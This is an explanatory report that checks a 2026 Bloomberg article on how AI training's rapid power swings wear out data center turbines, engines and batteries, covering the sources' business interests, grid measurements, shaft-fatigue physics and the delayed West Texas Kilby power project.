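# Project delays and industry responses to volatile AI power demand in 2026

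## What Bloomberg reported in August 2026

An AI data center is a building or campus full of processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest draw as much electricity as a city. Unlike a city, they can add or shed a large part of that draw within seconds or even milliseconds, and each power swing strains the equipment that supplies the site. On 6 August 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation of the problem by Naureen S. Malik. She wrote that the swings were wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected, and were already delaying or curtailing some projects. Newspapers in Malaysia and Zimbabwe republished the article within a week.

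### Watts, chips and nines

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Data centers in the United States used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of the national total, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited in *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* (Mural, Pherwani and colleagues, 2026). That is an average of about 20 GW. The laboratory expects data centers to use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, an average of roughly 37 to 66 GW. A single one-gigawatt campus, a size developers now treat as ordinary, equals about a twentieth of the 2023 average.

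Most of the power goes to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. They do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, engineers build a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, and hundreds of thousands of GPUs may work in lockstep on that one job. In inference, the finished model answers users' requests, which arrive separately, so their power demands partly even out. Power grids have always depended on this effect, which Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) call load diversity in *From Barrier to Bridge*. Millions of small customers switch things on and off independently, so their total demand is smooth and predictable. Training lacks this diversity because one synchronized job drives the whole site's demand.

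A data center can buy electricity from the grid, the shared network of power plants and lines, or generate its own on site. On-site generation is called behind-the-meter power because it is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Developers have turned to it because a grid connection can take years. Some data centers start as islanded sites, which run on their own generators with no operating connection to the grid, and connect later.

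From either source, the electricity passes through a chain of equipment before it reaches a chip. On-site generators are often gas turbines, in which hot gas spins a shaft, or piston engines, which turn a crankshaft. Transformers change the voltage, and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) routes the current to the computer halls. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has a battery that can take over briefly if the supply fails. Power supplies in the racks, the cabinets that hold the GPUs, then convert alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips need. The same chain also powers the cooling plant. A power swing starts at the chips and travels back toward the generator unless something on the way, such as a battery or a flywheel, absorbs it.

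Operators express reliability as availability, the share of the year that a site has power, and describe it by the number of nines. The downtime a target allows is one minus the availability, multiplied by the 525,600 minutes in a year. That is almost nine hours a year for three nines (99.9%), 53 minutes for four nines (99.99%), and about 5.3 minutes for five nines (99.999%). A site with 80% availability would be without power for 73 days a year.

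### The article and its sources

Fortune republished the full Bloomberg article on the day it appeared, under the title *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026). The article draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe, including power suppliers, developers, grid operators, utilities, investors, insurers and regulators. Malik wrote that almost all of them said the physical stresses on the facilities were evident. She named eleven people. The others, at least two dozen, remained anonymous and made some of the most striking claims.

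| Claim | Who made it | Their business |
|---|---|---|
| Half the load of a gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds | Shannon Miller, Mainspring Energy | Makes on-site generators |
| Power use can spike 50% above design capacity for a split second | Drew Baglino, Heron Power | Develops equipment to manage the swings |
| Equipment cannot "swing that fast" | Jon Parrella, Terraflow Energy | Develops energy storage |
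| Turbines have cracked at small UK data centers | Andrew Cunningham, GeoPura | Supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power |
| Swings can destabilize the grid and damage equipment elsewhere on it | Sreemant Roy, Schneider Electric | Makes electrical equipment |
| Smoothing batteries have sometimes needed replacing within months or weeks | The Uptime Institute and unnamed people who work with operators | Advises on standards and reliability |
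| Cracked or worn parts can cause arc flashes, in which current jumps between conductors | Jennifer Scanlon, UL Solutions | Tests and certifies products |
| Cranks have broken off small gas engines | Several unnamed people | Not stated |
| Gas turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis | One unnamed person | Not stated |
| New sites have too little smoothing equipment | Several unnamed people | Not stated |
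| Some sites achieve uptime nearer 80% | One unnamed person | Finances data centers |
| A West Texas campus will get power in 2028, not 2027 | Chris James, Joulent | Develops the campus |

Few of the named sources in the middle column reported damage that has already happened. Cunningham reported cracked turbines, and the Uptime Institute reported short-lived batteries. Scanlon described what worn parts can do but did not report a case. Jason Hoffman of Switch, which builds and runs data centers, also spoke hypothetically, saying that if essential equipment fails early, the real cost is the idle computing capacity, not the broken pump or breaker. The Colossus claim comes from a single anonymous source, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to Malik's request for comment.

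Malik drew on documents as well as interviews to report the risk to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's power system, examined more than 33 GW of operating US data centers. It judged about three-quarters of their load models, the mathematical descriptions planners use to predict a site's demand, too poor to represent how the sites behave. This is good evidence that planners can't fully anticipate power swings, but it doesn't help establish whether those swings cracked a given turbine.

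Unlike the claims above, the claim about delays is not attributed to anyone. Malik wrote that "these issues are already causing delays or curtailing operations" at some facilities. Her example, the only delayed project in the article, comes from James. As she paraphrased him, his company had added engineering time to the schedule of a planned 2.67 GW campus so that it could reach the 99.999% reliability that Microsoft required. He did not mention power swings or broken parts, and the campus has not been built, so it cannot be an example of equipment wear. The example fits Malik's sentence if the extra engineering was meant to cope with swings, which is plausible, but the article does not report James saying so. The nearest support for curtailed operations is the anonymous financier's 80%, and there too readers have to infer the cause from the context.

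A later version of the article, on the insurance site Carrier Management, omits Microsoft and the 99.999% figure from the passage. It adds a follow-up statement from James, who said, "Data centers and the power supply cannot be built independently," because load, generation, storage, controls and grid connection all affect one another. This is closer to the subject of power swings, but he still did not name them as the reason for the lost year.

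Other outlets' summaries stated the claims with fewer qualifications. Business Report's *How millisecond demand swings are quietly destroying data center hardware* says "some developers", in the plural, are delaying projects to improve reliability, but names none. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), which carries a condensed text from Harare's Herald, presents the cracked turbines at Colossus as fact and omits that the claim came from a single anonymous source. The OECD's AI incident monitor also logged the damage, but its entry, *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), was machine-written from press coverage. All three accounts trace back to Malik's interviews and add no new witnesses.

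### What Shannon Miller said

Miller is the founder and president of Mainspring Energy, a California company. Malik attributed one statement to her, which compares a one-gigawatt site to Boston, as if half of a city that big "can flicker on and off every few seconds." The wording is Malik's paraphrase, since the article doesn't put it in quotation marks. The next sentence, about planned campuses more than five times bigger that would use nearly as much power as New York City, is Malik's own. Miller's comparison is worded the same way in The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) and in the later Carrier Management version.

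The article attributes to Miller no statement that power swings have delayed major projects, or any project.

She also did not make that claim when she discussed data centers at length elsewhere. In MCJ's *How Mainspring Energy Turns Fuel Into Power Without Combustion* (2026), a podcast interview recorded two months before the Bloomberg article, she mentioned uneven demand once, as a reason to buy generators that can ramp up and down: "there's also just variability in the load of the data center." She attributed delays to a shortage of electricity rather than to unsteady demand, most directly in Mainspring Energy's *In conversation*, a question-and-answer piece on the company's website. She said there that AI companies want to build as fast as they can but lack of power is stopping them. She gave the example of a customer whom the grid cannot reach for three years but Mainspring can supply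 in months.

Miller's comparison to Boston is reasonable as a description of scale. Half of a gigawatt is 500 MW, and Bashir and colleagues, three academics and one author from the energy company SwitchDin, independently describe a training campus that draws as much power as a mid-sized city and swings by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. Miller described a site that drops to half its load and then recovers, whereas Baglino described a 1 GW facility that briefly draws 1.5 GW, more than its designers planned for. Neither said how often this happens at real sites or which sites they had in mind.

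### Who sells a remedy

Five of the eleven people named work for companies marketing products to address the problem. Malik made this fairly clear for Heron Power, Terraflow and GeoPura. Heron Power's equipment is meant for the servers that the chipmaker Nvidia plans for 2027. Parrella had been publicly arguing for storage for months. In May he appeared on the solar industry podcast SunCast (2026) in an episode about how AI campuses strain the grid and how batteries might buffer it.

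Mainspring's interest is harder to see from the article, which says only that the company works on "micro-grid projects." Mainspring makes generators. Its linear generator makes fuel react without a flame, and the pressure pushes magnets back and forth through copper coils, so it has no spinning shaft to crack or crank to break. On the MCJ podcast, Miller said that Mainspring often sells it alongside large gas turbines, which run steadily while the linear generators ramp up and down. She also argued that using many small units makes the power supply more reliable. Each unit produces 250 kilowatts, so a 50 MW plant has 200 of them. She said that 48 MW will very probably be running at any moment, whereas maintenance on a single 50 MW turbine shuts off the whole supply.

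Latitude Media's *Inside Mainspring's plan to wrangle the ripple effects of the AI boom* reports that Mainspring has about half a dozen data center projects in active development. It also repeats press reports of a $1 billion pipeline and a possible stock market listing, on which the company declined to comment. Two months after the Bloomberg article, Mainspring agreed to sell the utility American Electric Power up to 1.6 GW of generators through 2034, with the first 190 MW due for delivery from 2027, according to Power Online's *Mainspring Energy Signs Landmark 1.6 GW Agreement With AEP* (2026).

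The named sources also have business connections to one another. Mainspring Energy's June press release, *Mainspring Appoints Former Cummins Chair & CEO Tom Linebarger as CEO* (2026), lists Schneider Electric, Roy's employer, as a partner. Miller said on the podcast that Chevron is one of Mainspring's strategic investors, and Chevron is developing the West Texas campus with James's company.

The testimony may still be true. Operators call battery and generator suppliers when a machine fails, so the suppliers see damage that outsiders do not. But they have good reason to dwell on the worst cases, and nobody in the article says how many turbines were damaged, at how many sites, or out of how many running. The suppliers' claims about the size of the swings are credible because Bashir and colleagues give the same order of magnitude, but their claims about how common the damage is are less reliable.

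The remaining six have other interests. The Uptime Institute sells advice and UL Solutions sells testing, so both benefit when operators are worried, though less directly than a battery maker does. Amber Villegas-Williamson, the institute's principal consultant, is probably the most useful named witness in the article. She said the battery problem occurs in the Middle East, Africa, Europe and the US. Switch and Joulent build sites and need customers and lenders to trust them, and a year of careful engineering is about the most flattering explanation Joulent could give for a late project. Dion Harris speaks for Nvidia, whose chips cause the swings. He said the company had worked more closely with power experts since it developed its Blackwell chips. In the remarks Malik printed, he neither confirmed nor disputed the damage. Only Martha Symko-Davies works for a public body, the National Laboratory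 of the Rockies in Colorado, and she discussed its new test site for AI loads, not failures.

Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* later gave some support to the Bloomberg article's account of damage. In it, Catherine Boudreau wrote on 28 October that she had been hearing of large power providers and construction contractors getting more and more calls from data center developers with wrecked gas turbines. These accounts are second-hand, and the damage may have another cause. Boudreau wrote that the developers needed help because they had no operations and maintenance expertise of their own, and a badly run turbine can fail even under a steady load.

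## How AI training makes power demand swing, and how the swings wear out equipment

### One training step

A training run repeats one short cycle, called a training step, over and over. In each step, every GPU runs its share of the data through the model, measures the error in the output and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. This dense arithmetic keeps the chips close to full power. The GPUs then exchange their results so that they all start the next step from the same updated model. Most of the arithmetic stops during the exchange, and power draw stays low until the slowest GPU has finished.

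*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) quantifies this cycle using published measurements of GPUs. Each step lasts between about 0.7 and 2 seconds. Computing takes 55% to 80% of that time, and demand falls by an average of 30% while the GPUs synchronize. At a site whose processors draw 100 MW while computing, demand would therefore fall by 30 MW and recover about once a second. For fine-tuning, in which engineers adapt a trained model to a particular task, the paper assumes a drop of 80%.

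Engineers usually describe the cycle by its frequency in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) models training demand as a square wave that jumps between a high and a low level at 0.05 to 1 Hz, typically by tens of megawatts. One of the paper's profiles alternates between 50% and 100% of a site's rated load once a second, and the paper cites reports of drops to 10%. Shannon Miller's description of half a site flickering on and off is within that range.

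A square wave also contains faster oscillations, called harmonics, at whole multiples of its basic frequency. Let P be half the difference between the high and low levels, and D the fraction of each cycle that the site spends at the high level. The amplitude of harmonic number h, measured from the average to the peak, is then

(4P / πh) × |sin(πhD)|

For a site that spends equal time at 50 MW and 100 MW, P is 25 MW. The formula gives amplitudes of 32 MW at the basic frequency, 11 MW at three times that frequency and 6 MW at five times. Krajacic and colleagues also mention separate fluctuations at 5 to 30 Hz during the compute phase. The fast components are much smaller than the main swing, but they matter because turbine shafts have natural frequencies in the same range.

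### Why the swings add together

Suppose each of 100,000 GPUs cuts its power draw by 300 watts during every training step. If they work in lockstep, the site's demand falls by 30 MW. If they ran unrelated jobs, load diversity would make the typical variation in total demand grow only with the square root of the number of GPUs, to about 316 times 300 watts, or 0.1 MW. Synchronization therefore makes the swing about 300 times larger.

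Power swings at separate data centers can also reinforce one another, though less reliably. Krajacic and colleagues calculated how two sites swinging at the same frequency affect a point on the grid. The effects reinforce each other if they arrive less than a quarter of a cycle apart. Two equal swings produce a smaller oscillation than one alone only if their effects arrive more than a third of a cycle apart. Sites that run unrelated jobs don't coordinate the timing of their swings, so planners can't count on the swings canceling out.

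Other events interrupt the regular cycle of power demand. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which engineers can restart the job, and GPUs may wait at low power until the save is complete. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (2026), by Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, notes that starting a job can raise demand by up to 70% of the site's rating in a short time. A crash can cut demand just as abruptly. Every training step needs results from every GPU, so one failed part can halt the whole job and drop the site toward idle until operators reload the last checkpoint. These events are isolated, whereas the training steps cause regular swings that can repeat for weeks.

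### Measurements at real sites

The most informative public record of that rhythm comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025, a transmission line near a 100 MW data center went out of service. Power on the line still supplying the area swung by 10 to 15 MW, which triggered overload alarms, and operators suspected that the weakened grid had become unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues investigated in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, using synchrophasors, precisely timed measurements of voltage and current taken many times a second.

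They traced the swings to the data center, whose demand was cycling at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. The cycling had also occurred before the outage, but it became easier to see when the outage forced the area's whole supply onto one line. By coincidence, the cycling had paused just before the outage, so the outage appeared to have caused it.

The utility's records also cover roughly a year of the site's operation. A 0.7 Hz cycle dominated in the summer of 2024 and did not return. The 0.40 Hz cycle appeared almost a year after the site opened. The most common cycle overall was slower, at 0.2 Hz. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree et al., 2026) identifies the site as an AI training load and reports that its pattern can change completely every few days, as operators change jobs and settings. The paper also reports five bursts of activity at 1 to 7 Hz in one three-hour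 window.

The swings were 10% to 15% of the site's rating, well below the 30% that Ko and Zhu assume and the 50% in Miller's comparison. One 100 MW site can't establish how much demand swings at a gigawatt campus, but there is little other field evidence. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) compiles 19 entries of field evidence on large computing loads, and the entry for this site is the only one that records a workload cycle.

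Dominion's other well-known measurement was a 14.7 Hz oscillation that lasted about two hours in the summer of 2024. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues say that an unstable UPS caused it and that the data center was not an AI training site. The UPS uses automatic control to convert incoming alternating current to direct current. Mishra (2025), in *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center*, attributes such events to controllers that were tuned for normal conditions and responded erratically when the grid changed. An oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz first lost its damping, then gave way to a sustained one above 14 Hz. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the facility's owner confirmed that the input stage of the UPS units was responsible.

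Power electronics also caused the oscillation at a Meta data center, where the servers' power supplies interacted with the building's electrical network. Engineers measured components at 49 and 71 Hz at the main switchboard and the racks. Both came from a single disturbance, because varying the strength of a 60 Hz current 11 times a second produces components at 60 minus 11 and 60 plus 11 Hz. Shah's *Data Center Power System* (2025) therefore lists it as an 11 Hz oscillation. Shah dates it to 2018, while Cheerla and Yogarathnam give 2017. Meta resolved the problem in 2020 and now requires power supplies to remain stable on a weak electrical supply and buildings to provide a strong one.

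Slow and fast oscillations can also occur together. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists a data center in the Midwest where a disturbance once a second repeatedly set off an oscillation at about 11 Hz. A training cycle could cause such a disturbance, but so could an unrelated fault. In the 14.7 Hz case, the outside disturbance was a voltage sag that recurred every second. The remedy depends on the cause. Steadier computing would shrink the 0.2 to 0.7 Hz cycles at the Dominion site, but it would not have fixed an unstable UPS.

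### Can demand exceed design capacity by half?

None of these measurements shows a spike like the one Drew Baglino of Heron Power described to Malik, in which a 1 GW facility uses 1.5 GW "for a split second." Such a spike is more plausible for the chips than for the facility. A GPU can change its power use within microseconds, but it doesn't draw power directly from the grid. Capacitors in its power supply cover sudden demand, while the current flowing into the supply stays nearly constant for one or two AC cycles, or 17 to 33 milliseconds in the United States.

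Cheerla and Yogarathnam therefore put the fastest possible ramp for a whole facility at roughly 50 milliseconds. They take the figure from *Large Loads Behaviors, Capabilities, and Limitations* (2026), a report by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit association of power experts.

This limit slows the rise in demand without capping its peak, but it still greatly reduces short spikes. For example, every GPU at a 1 GW site might overshoot at once, adding 500 MW for one millisecond. If the power supplies spread that energy over 50 milliseconds, the facility's demand would rise by only 10 MW, or 1%. To reach 1.5 GW at the grid connection, the overshoot would have to last for tens of milliseconds across the entire site.

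Baglino's "split second" is long enough to allow that, so the 50-millisecond limit is consistent with his claim. But the Dominion site's swings were a small fraction of its rating, and the square-wave profile that Krajacic and colleagues model peaks at 100% of rated load. A 50% overshoot is plausible inside the racks, where designers must size components for it, but none of these measurements supports the claim that a power plant or grid connection has to supply it.

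### How a swing cracks a shaft

Even a 50-millisecond ramp is quick for a large rotating machine. The rotor of a turbine generator is a row of heavy parts, mainly the turbine stages and the generator itself, joined by sections of steel shaft. Hot gas or steam turns the turbine stages, and the generator resists with a torque that rises and falls with electrical demand. When demand jumps, the generator slows very slightly before the turbine stages do, which twists the shaft between them. The shaft then springs back and oscillates at its natural frequencies.

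A single twist of this kind rarely does harm. Hossain and colleagues cite an IEEE working group that considered a sudden change in power safe for the shaft if it was below 50% of the generator's rating. That guidance covers isolated switching events. A power swing that repeats at one of the shaft's natural frequencies is far more dangerous, because each push adds to the twist left by the one before. Torsional oscillations also fade slowly, with time constants of 4 to 30 seconds, so the effects of hundreds of small pushes can accumulate. The same effect, from a different cause, broke a generator's shaft system at the Mohave power plant in Nevada in 1970 and again in 1971, when the generator resonated with the transmission network.

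The stress in a shaft section depends on how far its two ends have turned relative to each other:

stress = G × R × (difference in angle) / L

Here R is the radius of the section, L is its length, and G is the shear stiffness of the steel, about 83 billion pascals. Fatigue comes mainly from the alternating part of the stress, which is half the difference between its highest and lowest values.

Metallurgists measure fatigue by loading steel samples back and forth until they break. They plot the stress amplitude, S, against the number of cycles to failure, N. On this S-N curve, a higher stress means fewer cycles. Below a level called the endurance limit, practically no fatigue damage occurs. A working shaft has less margin than a sample with no steady load, because it also carries the constant torque from the turbine. Engineers allow for this with the Goodman line:

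allowed amplitude = endurance limit × (1 − steady stress / breaking stress)

Above the allowed amplitude, every cycle uses up some of the shaft's life. Under the Palmgren-Miner rule, a shaft that has gone through n cycles at a stress it could survive for N cycles has used n/N of its life, and it fails when the fractions for all stress levels add up to one. A million cycles takes about 14 hours at 20 Hz and 29 days at 0.4 Hz. But the 0.4 Hz swing is far below the shaft's natural frequencies and twists the shaft much less per megawatt.

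Shah's team at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, tested the first part of this chain on real hardware. They connected a 2.5 megavolt-ampere generator (about 2.5 MW) to equipment that imitated a data center's load. When the load moved up and down by 1 MW, with ramps of 30 milliseconds, the shaft oscillated strongly. When a battery absorbed the fluctuations, the generator's output stayed almost flat. The test was severe, since a swing of 1 MW in each direction is 40% of the generator's rating. It demonstrated the oscillation that leads to fatigue but did not show a crack forming.

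### How large a swing is permissible

Two sets of researchers calculated in 2026 how much a data center's demand may swing before it endangers a shaft. Hossain and colleagues divide the alternating stress that the Goodman line allows by the stress that each megawatt of swing at the generator's terminals produces. They repeat this for every shaft section and every frequency below the grid's, then take the lowest result as the limit. A second limit holds the deviation in the generator's frequency to 1.5 Hz to protect the turbine blades, which can vibrate when the rotor's speed varies.

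In a simulated grid with two turbine generators, the permissible amplitudes for repeated power swings were 1.17% and 1.02% of the machines' ratings, or 10.6 and 9.2 MW. These limits are far below the 50% allowed for a single jump, mostly because of resonance: they are lowest when the swings match the natural frequencies of the generators' shafts.

A data center's power demand can swing by more than a generator's limit because each generator receives only part of the swing. At one location, the generator with the 9.2 MW limit received 28% of the swing, so the data center could swing by about 32 MW. When several data centers affect the same generator, they must share its limit. In a larger simulated grid, each of twelve locations could host a swing of 35 to 84 MW if no other location was swinging. When all twelve swung by these amounts at once, one generator's output varied by 56 MW, although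 its limit was 19 MW, and the damage calculation predicted that its shaft would break. Setting the limits for all twelve locations together reduced them to between 6 and 13 MW each.

These limits are deliberately cautious. Hossain and colleagues assume that the peaks of all the oscillations coincide, and they apply the same limit at harmless frequencies as at the most dangerous one. At the location with the 32 MW limit, a fuller model gave a limit of 71 MW. Their later simulation of a synthetic Texas grid assumes a limit of 1% of generator rating, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. Tesla, which funded the work and employs two of its authors, sells battery storage and would benefit from a strict limit, though others can check the calculation.

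Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an even lower minimum in *DC-TORQ*, but only in narrow frequency bands. The team, from Dartmouth College and the grid operator ISO New England, used shaft data from three real generating units in a simulated grid of ten generators. They assumed that an alternating torque of up to 10% of a machine's reference torque is acceptable, rather than deriving a stress limit from the steel. At one location, the permissible amplitude fell to 1.17 MW at 22.39 Hz, with similar low points near 19.08 and 30.05 Hz. Away from these resonances, it was hundreds or thousands of megawatts.

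A 20 MW swing in demand at 22.39 Hz made the torque in one shaft vary by 3.4 times the reference value from peak to peak. This variation took about 19 seconds to reach 99% of its full size. The worst torque ranged from 2.5 to 11.5 times the reference value, depending on where the data center was on the grid. Tang and colleagues checked their method against detailed simulations, not against a damaged machine, and they note that estimating cumulative fatigue would require the actual loading history.

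An ordinary training cycle is much slower than these resonances. Chatterjee (2026), an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that AI training may force oscillations at 0.1 to 1 Hz and at 5 to 59 Hz. Only the higher band overlaps with the resonances that Tang and colleagues found. The square-wave formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a slow cycle's swing reaches the resonant frequencies. If the Dominion site's demand were a perfect square wave of 15 MW at 0.4 Hz, its 55th harmonic, at 22 Hz, would have an amplitude of only 0.17 MW. For a gigawatt site whose load drops by half in each step, the same harmonic would have an amplitude of 5.8 MW, several times the lowest limit in Tang and colleagues' model.

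Real demand would produce weaker high harmonics than a square wave, because it ramps up and down over tens of milliseconds. Training steps also vary in length, by about 10% in Ko and Zhu's model, which makes it hard for a high harmonic to stay at a narrow resonance long enough to build up strong vibrations. The basic training cycle therefore seems to pose only a modest threat to large turbine shafts on the grid, even at a scale that would cause concern in a worst-case calculation. Faster fluctuations within the compute phase, or a persistent oscillation from power electronics, could do more harm with smaller power swings if they matched one of the shaft's natural frequencies.

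### Generators on the data center's own site

The grid also weakens a swing as it spreads. The power plant closest to Dominion's 100 MW data center has four gas turbines with a combined capacity of 700 MW, and Mishra and colleagues found no relevant response in any of them. The swing had spread across several transformers and lines before it reached the plant. This is reassuring about slow swings, but the analysis used 30 measurements a second, which can't reveal oscillations above 15 Hz. Most of the torsional frequencies in the simulated grids are higher than that.

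An islanded site has no wider grid to share the load. If the same 10 to 15 MW swing fell on 100 MW of on-site generation, each machine would have to follow a swing of 10% to 15% of its rating. That is at least ten times the permissible amplitude in Hossain and colleagues' worst case, or at least five times if the measured swing runs from trough to peak. The swing would threaten the shaft in the same way only if it had a component at the right frequency. Still, torsional fatigue is most plausible at sites with behind-the-meter power, which lends some support to the accounts of cracked turbines in Malik's article, including the one about xAI's Colossus.

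The support is indirect. The 1% figure comes from models of large power-station units, and small turbines have different shafts with different natural frequencies. The accounts also don't include where the turbines cracked. Torsion would be an obvious possible cause of a cracked shaft, but vibration, heat or a manufacturing defect could have cracked a blade or casing.

### Cranks, heat and arcs

Small gas engines have a related weakness. Their pistons push on the offset arms, or cranks, of a crankshaft, twisting it slightly each time a cylinder fires. Designers plan for these pulses by adding dampers or avoiding speeds at which the shaft would resonate. Rapid changes in electrical load also twist the shaft through the generator, possibly at frequencies the designers did not plan for. Stress concentrates at the corner where a crank joins the shaft, so a fatigue crack there could eventually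 break the crank off. Several of Malik's anonymous sources said that cranks had broken off.

This mechanism is consistent with the crankshaft failures, but it is an inference. Misalignment, poor lubrication and misfiring also break crankshafts, and the sources include no load records that would distinguish between these causes. The limits for turbine generators don't help either, because an engine's shaft has a different shape and already carries a much less steady torque.

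Repeated heating and cooling, called thermal cycling, causes fatigue even in parts that don't rotate. Metal expands as it warms and contracts as it cools, which strains joints between materials that expand by different amounts. The length of a power swing determines which parts it affects. A thin connection inside a power converter can warm and cool within a single training step. A transformer or turbine casing is too massive to warm and cool noticeably in a one-second cycle and responds mainly to its average load, so a job that stops for an hour and then restarts strains it more. Cooling pumps and fans could wear for a different reason if their controls keep changing their speed to follow the heat from the chips, though Malik's article describes no specific cooling failure.

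Such wear can eventually cause an arc flash. Repeated heating or vibration can loosen an electrical joint or crack the insulation around it. A loose joint has higher resistance, so it gets hotter and deteriorates further. If the insulation fails, the resulting arc releases intense heat and disturbs the voltage nearby. Jennifer Scanlon of UL Solutions told Malik that such an arc could damage AI chips, which cost far more than the worn connection. An ordinary loose bolt can produce the same kind of arc, so investigators would need the failed part and a record of the site's power swings to determine the cause.

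## The West Texas project that moved from 2027 to 2028

The campus that Chris James described to Malik will get its electricity from Project Kilby, a 2.67 GW gas-fired plant that Chevron and Joulent want to build near Pecos, in Reeves County, West Texas. Chevron's subsidiary Energy Forge One signed the supply contract with Microsoft. Joulent is the power-development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1. Kilby is the only delayed project in the Bloomberg article, so it matters whether power swings delayed it. The companies' announcements show when the date moved and what else was unsettled at the time.

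### Eighteen months of announcements

The 2027 date predates the West Texas project. In January 2025, Chevron, Engine No. 1 and the turbine maker GE Vernova announced a venture to build gas plants beside data centers. They aimed to build up to 4 GW and begin service by the end of 2027, according to Chapman's *Chevron will help build power plants to tackle the ‘biggest energy challenge’* (2025). The partners planned to use seven large turbines but had not chosen a site, so the date was a goal for the whole venture.

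In November 2025, Chevron was in exclusive talks with an unnamed customer about its West Texas project. Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) reports that Chevron planned to make a final investment decision, which commits the money to build the project, early in 2026 and to begin operation in 2027.

On 1 April 2026, Chevron, Microsoft and Engine No. 1 said they had entered an exclusivity agreement. *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal on powering West Texas* (Blum, 2026) reported that the plant could start "as early as late 2027", though the companies had not finalized any commercial terms. On 22 June, Chevron announced a 20-year contract. Its press release, published by Power Online as *Chevron Signs 20-Year Power Agreement With Microsoft For West Texas Data Center* (2026), put first power in 2028 and the investment decision at the end of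 2026. The release did not mention the earlier dates or explain the change. In August, James attributed the change to extra engineering time to reach 99.999%.

The delay could be anywhere from a few weeks to about a year, because first power moved from late 2027 to an unspecified point in 2028. The plant will then ramp up through 2031, according to *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026). RBN Energy (2026) reports that twelve smaller turbines will run first, followed by seven large ones, and that the plant will connect to the Texas grid in 2030 or 2031. Kilby will therefore be an islanded site for two years or more.

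Chevron does not appear to have announced the investment decision by early December 2026. Jeff Gustavson, who runs the company's New Energies business, said in the *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call* (2026) on 31 July that he still expected the decision "later this year" and that permitting and engineering were progressing toward it.

### Why five nines takes engineering time

Every gas turbine is down for far more than the 5.3 minutes a year that five nines (99.999% availability) allows, because it has to stop for maintenance and occasionally breaks down. Developers therefore install more turbines than the load requires.

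Suppose a site needs ten equal units running, and each unit is available 95% of the time. Suppose also that the units fail independently, so that one breakdown does not make another more likely. If the site has n units, the chance that exactly k of them are down at a given moment is

C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k units out of n. With twelve units, the site has enough power when none, one or two are down. Those chances are 54.0%, 34.1% and 9.9%, which add up to 98.0%. Repeating the sum for other numbers of units gives these results:

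| Units installed | Share of time with at least ten available | Shortfall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 146 days |
| 12 | 98.0% | 7 days |
| 13 | 99.69% | 27 hours |
| 14 | 99.96% | 3.7 hours |
| 15 | 99.995% | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 99.9994% | 3.1 minutes |

The site needs at least sixteen units to exceed 99.999% availability, which means 60% more generating capacity than its load. With more reliable units, each available 98% of the time, fourteen would be enough.

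The same arithmetic shows why Kilby's first phase could be difficult. If its twelve smaller turbines were each available 95% of the time and had no backup, they could supply only six turbines' worth of load with 99.999% reliability. Seven would just miss that target. The 95% is only an illustration, and operators can do better than the formula by scheduling maintenance so that few units are out at once. They can also use batteries to cover short gaps.

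Large turbines also make the problem harder because the site loses more power when one stops. Chevron's release says the seven large turbines will provide most of the 2.67 GW, so each must supply somewhere between 190 and 380 MW. If one stops at full output, the rest of the site has to replace that power almost immediately. A large gas turbine takes minutes to start and connect, so the spare capacity has to be running already, or a battery has to fill the gap.

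### A swing reaches every unit at once

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that units fail independently. It multiplies small probabilities together, so the chance that seven of sixteen units are down at once is tiny only if nothing links their failures. A contaminated gas supply, a faulty control system or a large power swing can disable several units together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

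On an islanded site, all the turbine generators turn in step and share the load. When the data center suddenly sheds demand, they all speed up together, and when demand returns, they all slow down. Each generator has protective equipment that disconnects it if the frequency strays too far from normal. If every unit has the same settings, a swing large enough to disconnect one may disconnect them all. Units can also disconnect one after another, because when one drops out during a swing, the others must pick up its share of the load, which lowers the frequency further.

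Running spare units reduces how much load each generator loses in a sudden drop. If the load of the ten-unit site fell by half, each generator would lose 50% of its rated output with ten running, or about 31% with sixteen. But the drop would still hit all sixteen at the same instant, and adding a seventeenth would barely reduce each unit's share.

Even rare shared failures are enough to make the site miss its target. Suppose that 99% of each unit's downtime is independent and the other 1% affects every unit at once. Each unit is down 5% of the time, so the shared outages take up 0.05% of the year, or about 4.4 hours. No number of spares can then raise availability above 99.95%. For the sixteen-unit site to keep its 99.999% availability, shared failures could take up only about two minutes a year, or less than 0.01% of each unit's downtime.

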